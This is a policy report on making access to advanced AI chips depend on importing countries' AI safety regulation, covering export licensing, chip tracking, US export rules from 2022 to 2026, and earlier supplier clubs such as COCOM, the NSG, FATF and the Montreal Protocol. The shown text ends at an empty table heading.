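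Most other recent models concern a race between two sides, and they bear on whether states want restraint in the first place. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at 60 percent of racing speed, two firms that go no faster than safety research get 6 percent growth without the danger. Both are then better off going slowly together if racing carries more than about a 4 percent yearly risk of disaster, though each may still be tempted to race alone. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

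*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence. If both fear a loss of control enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In a third case, the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it. The model does not include chip controls, which would widen the gap between the two states and so might make it safer for the leader to pause. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

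*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler two-bloc model to compare possible agreements. The most stable agreement is the one where breaking it first least improves a side's chance of winning the race. By that test, a chip club would be more stable if it delivered chips to new members in small batches, so that a departing country would not take a large stock with it.

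In the simulation *GPS-Bench* (2026), language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the 2022 US chip controls. Political actors wanted to expand the controls, while chipmakers and AI labs on both sides, along with the toolmakers, TSMC, the European Union and India, wanted to calibrate them. The players formed 77 coalitions to carry out joint projects, and none included both American and Chinese participants. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because the researchers gave each model a record of its actor's past behaviour. The projects were also mostly investments in rival supply chains, with no offer of chips in return for safety rules.

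## How would access to chips be made conditional?

Suppose a country without a chip industry orders 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips for a new data centre. The H100 is now an older model, but rules and proposals often state their limits in H100s. A club of chip-supplying states would have to decide whether to fill the order and, if it did, check for years that the buyer kept to the terms.

### One order, from application to renewal

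The country would first need a certificate. Under the plans of Trager and colleagues or Belfield, an international body would examine its AI laws and its record of enforcing them. No such body exists. For now the US government sorts countries itself, mainly by alliance and by the risk that chips will end up in China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

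The seller would then apply for an export licence. Officials would ask for the purchase order, the names of the data centre's owners and main customers, and its security plan. Supplier states already have licensing offices that can check these documents, and the club would mainly add the certificate to what they check. The club would also have to settle whose licence counts, because an American company might design the chips and a Taiwanese one make them. If each member decided alone, a buyer refused by one could try another.

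During shipment, members would keep a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at every stage. Customs data can already reveal suspicious routes through third countries, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but it doesn't show where a particular chip went. The club would need a registry to track every advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Belfield's plan also starts with such a registry. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, so officials could register chips before they left the factory. A smuggler could copy a serial number, but engineers are studying how to identify a chip by tiny irregularities from its manufacture, which are harder to fake.

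Once the chips were running, inspectors could check a random sample against the registry. If the owner had secretly moved 1,000 of the 100,000 chips elsewhere, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If the owner had moved only 100, the chance would be 26 percent. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already makes some checks on buyers abroad, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it as short of resources for the job.

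Confirming that the chips are in the right building doesn't show what they are being used for. The operator's billing records and electricity use would help, though electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software identified AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

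When the licence came up for renewal, or the country asked for newer chips, the club would review the inspection results and reassess the country's regulator. If the club refused, members would stop further deliveries. That is also the main penalty available today, since no government can switch off chips it has already exported.

### Countries, companies, data centres and chips

A limit on a whole country is simple to state, but it treats a hospital the same as a reckless developer. Officials can be more precise by judging individual companies. For example, the Emirati company G42 obtained Nvidia chips after it sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). The negotiations took months and frustrated most of those involved.

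Companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries, so in May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

A data centre is hard to hide and stays in one place, but its customers change. Controls on individual chips would still apply when the chips moved, but most of the technology they need is unfinished. A safety club would have to certify countries, because only a government can compel its developers to run safety tests. It would also need controls on data centres and individual chips to check whether the chips stayed with approved buyers.

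### The Diffusion Framework

The US diffusion rule of January 2025, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came closest to a trial of conditional access, though a single state issued it rather than a club.

Eighteen allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy American chips almost without restriction. Countries under a US arms embargo were still barred from buying them. Each remaining country could import advanced chips with a total processing performance of up to 790 million units between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer needed no licence.

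The order for 100,000 H100s would have been twice the limit for a country in this middle group. The country could have doubled its limit through an agreement with Washington, but the order would then have used up its whole allowance through 2027.

A local company could instead have applied for trusted status, which required physical and cyber security measures and a promise not to use the chips to violate human rights. Its imports would not have counted towards the country's limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts the ceiling for such a company at 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. BIS set these allowances one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

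The last route was to let a large cloud company from an allied country build the data centre. Such a company could keep no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and less than 7 percent in any one country outside it. To put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in this country, it would therefore have needed more than 1.4 million worldwide. American cloud companies also had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

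BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified its controls partly by the danger that advanced models would help people make chemical or biological weapons. But its conditions covered who held the chips and how well the holders protected them. A country in the middle group could not have earned better access by making its own developers test their models, as it could in a safety club.

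Industry quickly objected, with Oracle calling the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". Oracle and Nvidia had sales to lose, but industry also argued on strategic grounds that countries facing limits and paperwork would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials answered that China could not yet export many advanced chips, since it was still smuggling in foreign ones for its own use. That was reasonable in 2025, though it depended on China's factories staying behind.

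Allies had a different complaint. European officials feared that the rule would restrict their access to chips they needed. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, so Germany could buy freely while Poland faced a limit. India was in the middle group with Poland.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. The episode is good evidence about how allies react to a ranking they had no part in drawing up, but it provides almost none about whether the limits would have worked, because they were withdrawn before they took effect.

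### What replaced it

The administration at first focused more narrowly on restricting China's access, according to the research company Kharon. It relaxed part of that policy in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China and introduced case-by-case review. The change carried out Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

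Two months later the Commerce Department was considering a system broader than Biden's. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft rules that would have required American permission for virtually every export of AI chips. Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported that, for orders of 200,000 chips or more, officials considered asking the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai objected that even projects with more than 1,000 chips would probably have had to disclose sensitive commercial information to Washington, without matching openness from the American side. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

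From April, the United States invited American companies to propose complete export packages of chips, models and applications. Kim (2026), in *US to Seek 'Full-Stack' AI Export Package Proposals From April 1*, reported that approved packages could get priority in licence reviews. An importing country might therefore get its chips sooner by buying more American technology. None of these measures gave importing countries a similar advantage for regulating AI well.

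### Renting instead of buying

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in another country. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if shipping them to China would have required a licence.

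The November 2026 rule, which also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, narrows this gap. It applies to data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips for such a data centre needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of linked sites and that the rule also covers later changes of use. The owner of the 100,000 chips would therefore need a licence if it began renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, even though the original sale was lawful.

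BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access to chips into line with existing controls on physical shipments. Data centres that already serve customers covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. American companies can still receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if exporters file reports.

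According to Stan, the Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might penalise them with measures such as import restrictions or new licence requirements. This is closer to a club's method than the rest of the rule, because it would hold governments responsible for enforcement on their own territory. But Washington alone would judge them, based on whether Chinese companies got access.

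A club could require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, report very large jobs and cut off developers that broke the rules. A customer could try to avoid being reported by splitting a large job among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that someone could hide a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 jobs of 10^22. Each provider would see only an ordinary customer, so providers in different countries would have to share information, which many of their customers would dislike.

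### What the hardware can do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. The table lists the main examples, including some that need no change to the chip.

| Readiness in 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export licences, physical inspections, analysis of trade data, cloud billing records, cutting off cloud customers |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
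| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several governments' approval, limits built into chips on how fast they exchange data |

Secure on-chip controls are among the tools a treaty would need most, but they are also among the least ready. Leading chip firms would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop them, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the work began now, the controls would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. By then, China or others may have built enough capacity of their own that the suppliers could no longer insist on the controls.

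Location checks are much closer to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. If someone had moved the chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 30 milliseconds for the reply.

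CSIS reports that critics worry owners could deceive the system with proxies or artificial delays. Delay alone can only make a chip look further from the server, so it would not make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Singapore. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. Missing replies are a more ordinary problem, and they prove little because some data centres have no outside connection and large operators don't run all their chips at once.

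*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It predicts that these checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to their shortcomings. It proposes that one organisation keep track of where each chip should be and that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. In a club, other members would probably want a say in choosing that third party.

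The cost of location checks looks modest. CSIS estimates less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of servers, before the firms' own compliance costs. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require the checks within 180 days. Critics say major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, while supporters think a software update would be enough. The bill was still before Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House.

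These features do not have to withstand every attack. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be extremely expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore argues for chips that show signs of tampering, so that inspectors can discover it later. Such chips would not help against a hidden weakness introduced in the design or at the factory, because every chip would then have the same flaw.

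### Chips that have already arrived

If the importing country broke the rules a year after delivery, the club could not take the 100,000 chips back. The usual answer is that chips age quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, enough chips to train a frontier model today would supply a quarter of the compute needed to train one next year, and a sixteenth the year after.

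But the same chips could reproduce today's models faster over time. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold in two years. After two years, the same stock of chips could therefore train about ten models like today's in the time it now needs for one. The ageing of chips thus does more to preserve the suppliers' lead than to protect against capabilities that are already dangerous.

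Members could also deliver the chips in batches of 25,000 every six months. If inspectors found a violation before the third batch, the country would keep the 50,000 already delivered. But an honest buyer would have to wait 18 months for the full cluster, which would delay large training runs because they need many chips at once.

Renting out chips offers more protection than selling them. If a company from a member state owned the chips, and preferably kept them on a member's territory, it could cut off a customer within a day. Cloud companies already suspend accounts, so this needs no new hardware. But the importing country would depend on a foreign company for its computing power, and many governments want their own data centres so that they can avoid that dependence.

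### A remote off-switch

Several designs would let suppliers slow or disable chips after delivery. In one, a chip needs a digital permit with a valid cryptographic signature. When the permit expires, the chip slows to 1 percent of its normal performance until someone renews the permit. Another design puts thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance of computing that runs down. If nobody renews the allowance, the circuits introduce faults and the chip stops working.

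Such a switch would make the threat of losing access far more serious. It would also give whoever held the keys power over hospitals and banks that used the chips, and they could use that power for purposes unrelated to AI safety. Even an unproven suspicion of a hidden switch can lead buyers to look for another supplier. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chip had hidden functions for tracking or disabling it. Nvidia denied this. CSIS compares the dispute with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan for encryption that the government could unlock, which helped foreign competitors sell their products as more trustworthy.

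One answer is to divide control among several governments, though the voting rule would matter a great deal to the buyer. If seven governments all had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut down the data centre by refusing. A single friendly government could keep it running if all seven had to agree before a chip was disabled. A majority rule would fall between the two, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

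A club could also begin without a switch, using chips that only report their location. As introduced, the Chip Security Act took a similar approach. It prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left more intrusive features for later study. Enforcement would be weaker without a switch, but buyers would have less reason to refuse the chips, and the technology for a secure switch isn't ready.

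### Layered controls

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a dependable chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower cost than its American rivals even though export controls had limited its computing power. Chatham House would keep the controls, but governments could also set compute thresholds for training powerful models, restrict who may run which queries on finished models and at what scale, and verify who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

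With several layers of checks, an evader would have to get past every one. If each of three checks independently stopped half of all attempts, only one in eight would succeed. In practice the checks would often fail together, since a front company with convincing papers might pass both the cloud company's identity check and the model developer's. Restrictions on queries also don't limit the use of a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

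Chatham House thinks the layers will work only if allies share them, because evaders look for gaps between national systems. It also warns middle powers against relying on AI technologies that Washington controls, given how often American policy has changed, and prefers a system in which no single actor controls every layer. A club could partly address that concern by having, for example, one member run the chip registry and another the location servers. The United States would still have the most control over the supply of chips, so the other members could keep those jobs only with its agreement.

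## How did earlier supplier clubs fare?

Small groups of governments have set terms of trade for the rest of the world before, and five of these groups are useful comparisons for a chip club. COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc and was succeeded by the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets conditions for nuclear exports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes rules against money laundering, and the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

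| | Founders | What members withhold | How they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1949–1994 | The United States and six West European allies | Arms, nuclear items and advanced industrial goods | Unanimity, even on single sales |
| NSG, 1975 | Seven nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union | Nuclear fuel, reactors and related equipment | Consensus on guidelines; each state licenses its own exports |
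| Wassenaar, 1996 | 33 states, including Russia | Arms and dual-use goods, as each member sees fit | Consensus on lists; each state licenses its own exports |
| FATF, 1989 | The G7, the European Commission and eight other countries | A clean record with the world's banks | Consensus, though one objector cannot always block a decision |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 46 signatories | Trade in ozone-destroying chemicals | Two-thirds majority to tighten limits, including most rich and most poor members |

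### COCOM

Western governments did not expect to match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO relied on better technology instead, so its members had to keep many civilian goods with military uses out of Soviet hands.

COCOM had no treaty, and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, doubts that the founders wrote anything down. At first, American aid kept members compliant. A US law called for ending aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the Eastern bloc, but Washington never cut any country off. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion, less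 than the trade, which had grown to $2.5 billion.

COCOM's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and then shrank to 118 by July 1958. Members could request an exception for a particular sale. Their delegates met every week in Paris, and any one could block a request, but they rejected only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31. It also requested about half of the exceptions COCOM approved between 1971 and 1975, probably because it led the world in computers, which were often on the list. Allies called this hypocrisy, and some suspected the United States of reviewing requests slowly to hold up its competitors.

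Governments openly overrode COCOM only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, they settled awkward sales privately or never submitted them to COCOM. As one French official put it, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." In 1962 the United States tried to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline through NATO, because it knew Britain would refuse in COCOM. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipemaking.

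After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its COCOM partners to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies. Companies could still cheat. In a 1981 deal, Toshiba Machine of Japan supplied the Soviet Union with four computerised milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, for $17.4 million. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* reports that officials in Tokyo were told the machines were a model that COCOM allowed. Norway admitted violations only in early 1987, and Japan, after months of delay, by July, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*.

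The military damage is uncertain. US officials first said that the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect, but later gave conflicting accounts of whether the submarines' propellers had become quieter before or after the sale (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). A Norwegian inquiry found that Kongsberg had sold other controls to European countries, which fitted them to milling equipment and re-exported them to the Soviet Union (Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*).

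COCOM shows that suppliers can restrain themselves for decades, but it is weak evidence about whether a club can attract outsiders, because the Soviet Union could not have earned access by changing its own rules. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same goods, never joined but cooperated informally to avoid a confrontation with COCOM's members.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

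In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by agreeing on common conditions for sales. The Soviet Union took part even though COCOM was still restricting exports to it, because both superpowers wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

In 1992 the NSG adopted its strictest condition, full-scope safeguards. A country without recognised nuclear-weapon status can buy the group's most sensitive items only if it opens all its nuclear activities, not just the imported plant, to IAEA inspectors. This test is fairly clear, and the suppliers do not have to carry out the inspections themselves. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all accepted full safeguards in the early 1990s and later joined the group. Changes of government probably mattered more to them than the suppliers'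 rules, but the group offered them a route to membership.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are supposed to tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that a buyer can't try one supplier after another. They are also expected not to make a sale another member has refused. But the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* notes that the rules are voluntary. In January 2001 Russia sent nuclear fuel to India, although 32 of the group's 34 members had said this would break Russia's commitments. Russia cited safety, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Carnegie Endowment describes this sale and later Chinese exports to Pakistan as tests of the group's credibility.

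In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps its military sites closed to inspectors. The United States had pressed for the exception. The group's decision, *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lists India's energy needs as one consideration. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept wider inspections of the civilian plants, refrain from exporting technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and align its export controls with the group's (*India NSG Exemption* (2008)).

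Supporters could fairly say that these promises brought a large outsider closer to the rules. The exception also showed other outsiders that a country with powerful friends could get access without meeting the main condition. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2016 that the group's purpose had been unclear since the exception. India and Pakistan both want to join, and each has a strong supporter inside the group, but neither has got in because the group admits members by consensus.

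The Nuclear Suppliers Group had grown to 48 members by 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), but the Carnegie Endowment found that the number of states able to supply the items on its control lists was growing faster than its membership. A chip club would face the same problem if new producers appeared outside it.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

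COCOM closed in March 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. By then its members wanted to help Russia buy and sell high technology, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes, and they made Russia a founding member of the successor body.

Wassenaar members gave up COCOM's power to block each other's sales. A member that approves a sale another has recently refused generally only has to notify the others. Adding items to the shared lists still requires consensus, and Russia has vetoed some since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the other members cannot remove Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and any attempt would need the votes of all 42 members, including Russia's.

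Members have therefore adopted new controls individually. During 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, Norway and others introduced national controls on technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan extended theirs. In September the United States created a licence exemption covering 24 technologies for countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries had already adopted or announced similar measures, though some did not qualify for every technology. SIPRI reports that the Russian veto led more states and the European Union to adopt such controls in 2025.

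This approach lets willing governments move quickly, but it leaves gaps. A company in the EU can move goods from a country that controls them to one that doesn't, and export them from there. Wassenaar still helps governments agree on what to control. SIPRI points out that members discussed quantum computers and semiconductors there before adopting national rules on them. Wassenaar's lists also influence non-members such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which apply similar controls. China applied to join in the 2000s, but members doubted its record on proliferation, the application stalled, and China lost interest.

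A chip club's voting rule may matter more than whether it admits a rival. If Wassenaar could add items by a large majority, Russia could still argue against new chip controls but could not stop them.

### The Financial Action Task Force

FATF is the closest precedent for judging countries by how they regulate their own firms. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It grew from 16 members to 38 by 2019, and its network, which includes nine regional bodies, covers more than 200 countries and territories, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). It has no founding treaty, and its standards are not legally binding, as *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* notes.

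A team of about five experts studies a country's laws and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting. FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and it puts the worst cases on a "black list". It updates both lists three times a year. FATF has also acted against its own members, grey-listing Turkey and South Africa. In 2023 it suspended Russia, and the suspension still stood in June 2026 (FATF, 2026).

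Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors enforce FATF's standards by doing less business in countries where FATF reports a risk, even though grey-listing does not forbid that business. Economists have tried to measure how much they cut back.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It compared the quarters around a listing with other quarters, using machine learning to choose controls such as growth and global interest rates. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) used newer data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and found a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It also found a sudden drop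 of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the date of publication, which would be hard to explain by a country's slower economic problems. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss.

For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, the older estimate implies a loss of $760 million in inflows per quarter, while the newer one implies $130 million to $260 million. Earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review also disagree. One found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments, and another found little effect on 38 tax havens. Banks have many other ways to judge risk, including commercial firms that profile individual customers, so they may learn little from the lists. The newer estimate seems more reliable because its methods better separate the effect of listing from the effects of the problems that led to it.

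Many governments have responded to grey-listing with reforms. In June 2026 FATF took Algeria and Namibia off the grey list after they completed their action plans, and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq. In October it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Evidently, a public list can get governments to change their laws if they know how to get off it. Lagarda and Verastegui leave open whether the new laws reduce money laundering. A chip club that certified regulators would have the same difficulty showing that AI had become safer.

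### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol came closest to what a chip club would hope to achieve. It began with 46 signatories in 1987 and now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. It first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and fire extinguishers.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators feared that CFC production would move to countries that stayed out. Article 4 therefore banned members from importing CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990, and a later amendment banned exports to them starting in 1993. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 parties, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so most of the market was inside the treaty from the start. A non-party could keep trading if it supplied data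 showing that it met the treaty's limits and the members found that it did.

The trade limits did not immediately bring in China and India, which had large home markets and expected to need many more refrigerators. The protocol already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay these countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991, followed in 1992 by India and by South Korea, which exported many manufactured goods to members. Because the fund and the trade limits arrived at about the same time, it's hard to say how much each contributed, but China and India had made financial help a condition of joining.

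Limiting CFCs also cost much less than the harm it prevented. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and provide more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the benefits would exceed $1.3 trillion even if the United States acted alone. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell substitutes.

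Some people still cheated. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s. After the 2010 deadline for ending production, scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace new emissions of one CFC partly to eastern China. No comparable measurement could reveal from abroad that an AI developer had skipped a safety test.

### Conditions that recur

Five cases cannot prove a rule, but the clubs that lasted or grew had several things in common.

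In the more successful clubs, members shared a fear that outweighed their rivalry. The Soviet threat held COCOM together, and fear of nuclear proliferation brought Moscow and Washington into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Wassenaar has had no comparable common threat since 2022, and its decisions on new technology have suffered. Chip-supplying states do not yet agree on how dangerous frontier AI is or whether China is the main reason to control it.

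A clear test for entry also helped. Full-scope safeguards and limits on CFCs gave outsiders definite requirements to meet, and FATF gives each listed country an action plan. The NSG's exception for India shows the harm in changing the test for a favoured applicant. An AI club would probably face requests for exceptions early, from large buyers whose investment its members want.

The clubs also kept their members' costs bearable. COCOM shortened its control list and approved nearly all requests for exceptions, and CFC producers had substitutes to sell. Some flexibility can save an agreement, but a safety club that granted exceptions as freely as COCOM did in the 1970s would soon have few restrictions left to enforce.

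Finally, outsiders needed an incentive to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol offered money and more time to comply, the NSG offered nuclear trade, and FATF offers an end to extra scrutiny. COCOM offered the Soviet Union nothing, so the Soviets' best response to the pipe embargo was to make more pipe themselves.

### What is different about chips

Advanced AI chips are general-purpose goods, unlike reactors or CFCs, so withholding them blocks many harmless uses. COCOM had this difficulty with computers, which made up 63 percent of the value of its approved exceptions in 1977. The United States was often the preferred or only supplier, which gave American companies more reason than others to ask for exceptions. The United States would also be tempted to seek exceptions in a chip club.

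The market is also much larger now than it was under COCOM. The export requests that COCOM refused in 1977 were worth $19 million, or roughly $100 million at today's prices. The true cost was higher, because firms surely didn't bother to request many other sales, but the refusals were still small next to Nvidia's estimated loss of $8 billion in one quarter from export controls.

Private companies would bear most of this loss. Banks also enforce FATF's standards at their own expense, but a bank that leaves a small, risky market often gives up little profit and avoids the danger of a large fine. A chipmaker that turns away a national AI programme may lose one of its biggest customers. Its home government would have to make it comply while investors, workers and buyers argued for the sale.

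## How close have chip-supplying states come to a club?

Chip-supplying states have coordinated a real restriction on sales once, in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan followed the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking machines. Most of them have since joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains. Neither arrangement makes access to chips depend on how a buyer's country regulates AI.

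### American controls and allied ones

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and machines for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The United States acted without first reaching any agreement with its allies, so Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASML could for a while take business that the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research had to turn down.

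Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023, but their governments never published a text. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, and neither set of rules mentions China by name. The Netherlands had kept ASML from sending EUV machines to China since 2019, so its new rules covered ASML's more advanced DUV machines.

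Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, partly because customers elsewhere had postponed deliveries. A chip club that announced its terms months before enforcing them could expect a similar rush.

In October 2023 the United States used its own rules to restrict exports of two older ASML lithography machines that Dutch controls did not cover. A year later the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for those machines. The restriction stayed in place, but the Dutch government regained the licensing decisions.

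The 2023 alignment worked fairly well, given that each of the three governments gave up sales the others could have taken. It was still far from a safety club, because the three kept separate export-control lists and licences, and China could not have regained access by supervising its AI developers better.

### The Chip 4 talks

In March 2022, the United States had also proposed a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which the press called Chip 4. Officials held a preliminary meeting that September, and more senior officials met by video in February 2023. They talked mainly about making supply chains more resilient, for example through early warning of shortages.

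South Korea was the most reluctant. China and Hong Kong were buying about 60 percent of its chip exports, and its officials avoided calling the group an alliance. The talks produced no published agreement. Even with one, the four could not have controlled lithography without the Netherlands and Germany. Taiwan did take part, which is much easier to arrange in an informal meeting than in a treaty.

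### Selling to China again

While allied controls on machines stayed in place, American policy on chips for China changed direction several times.

| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
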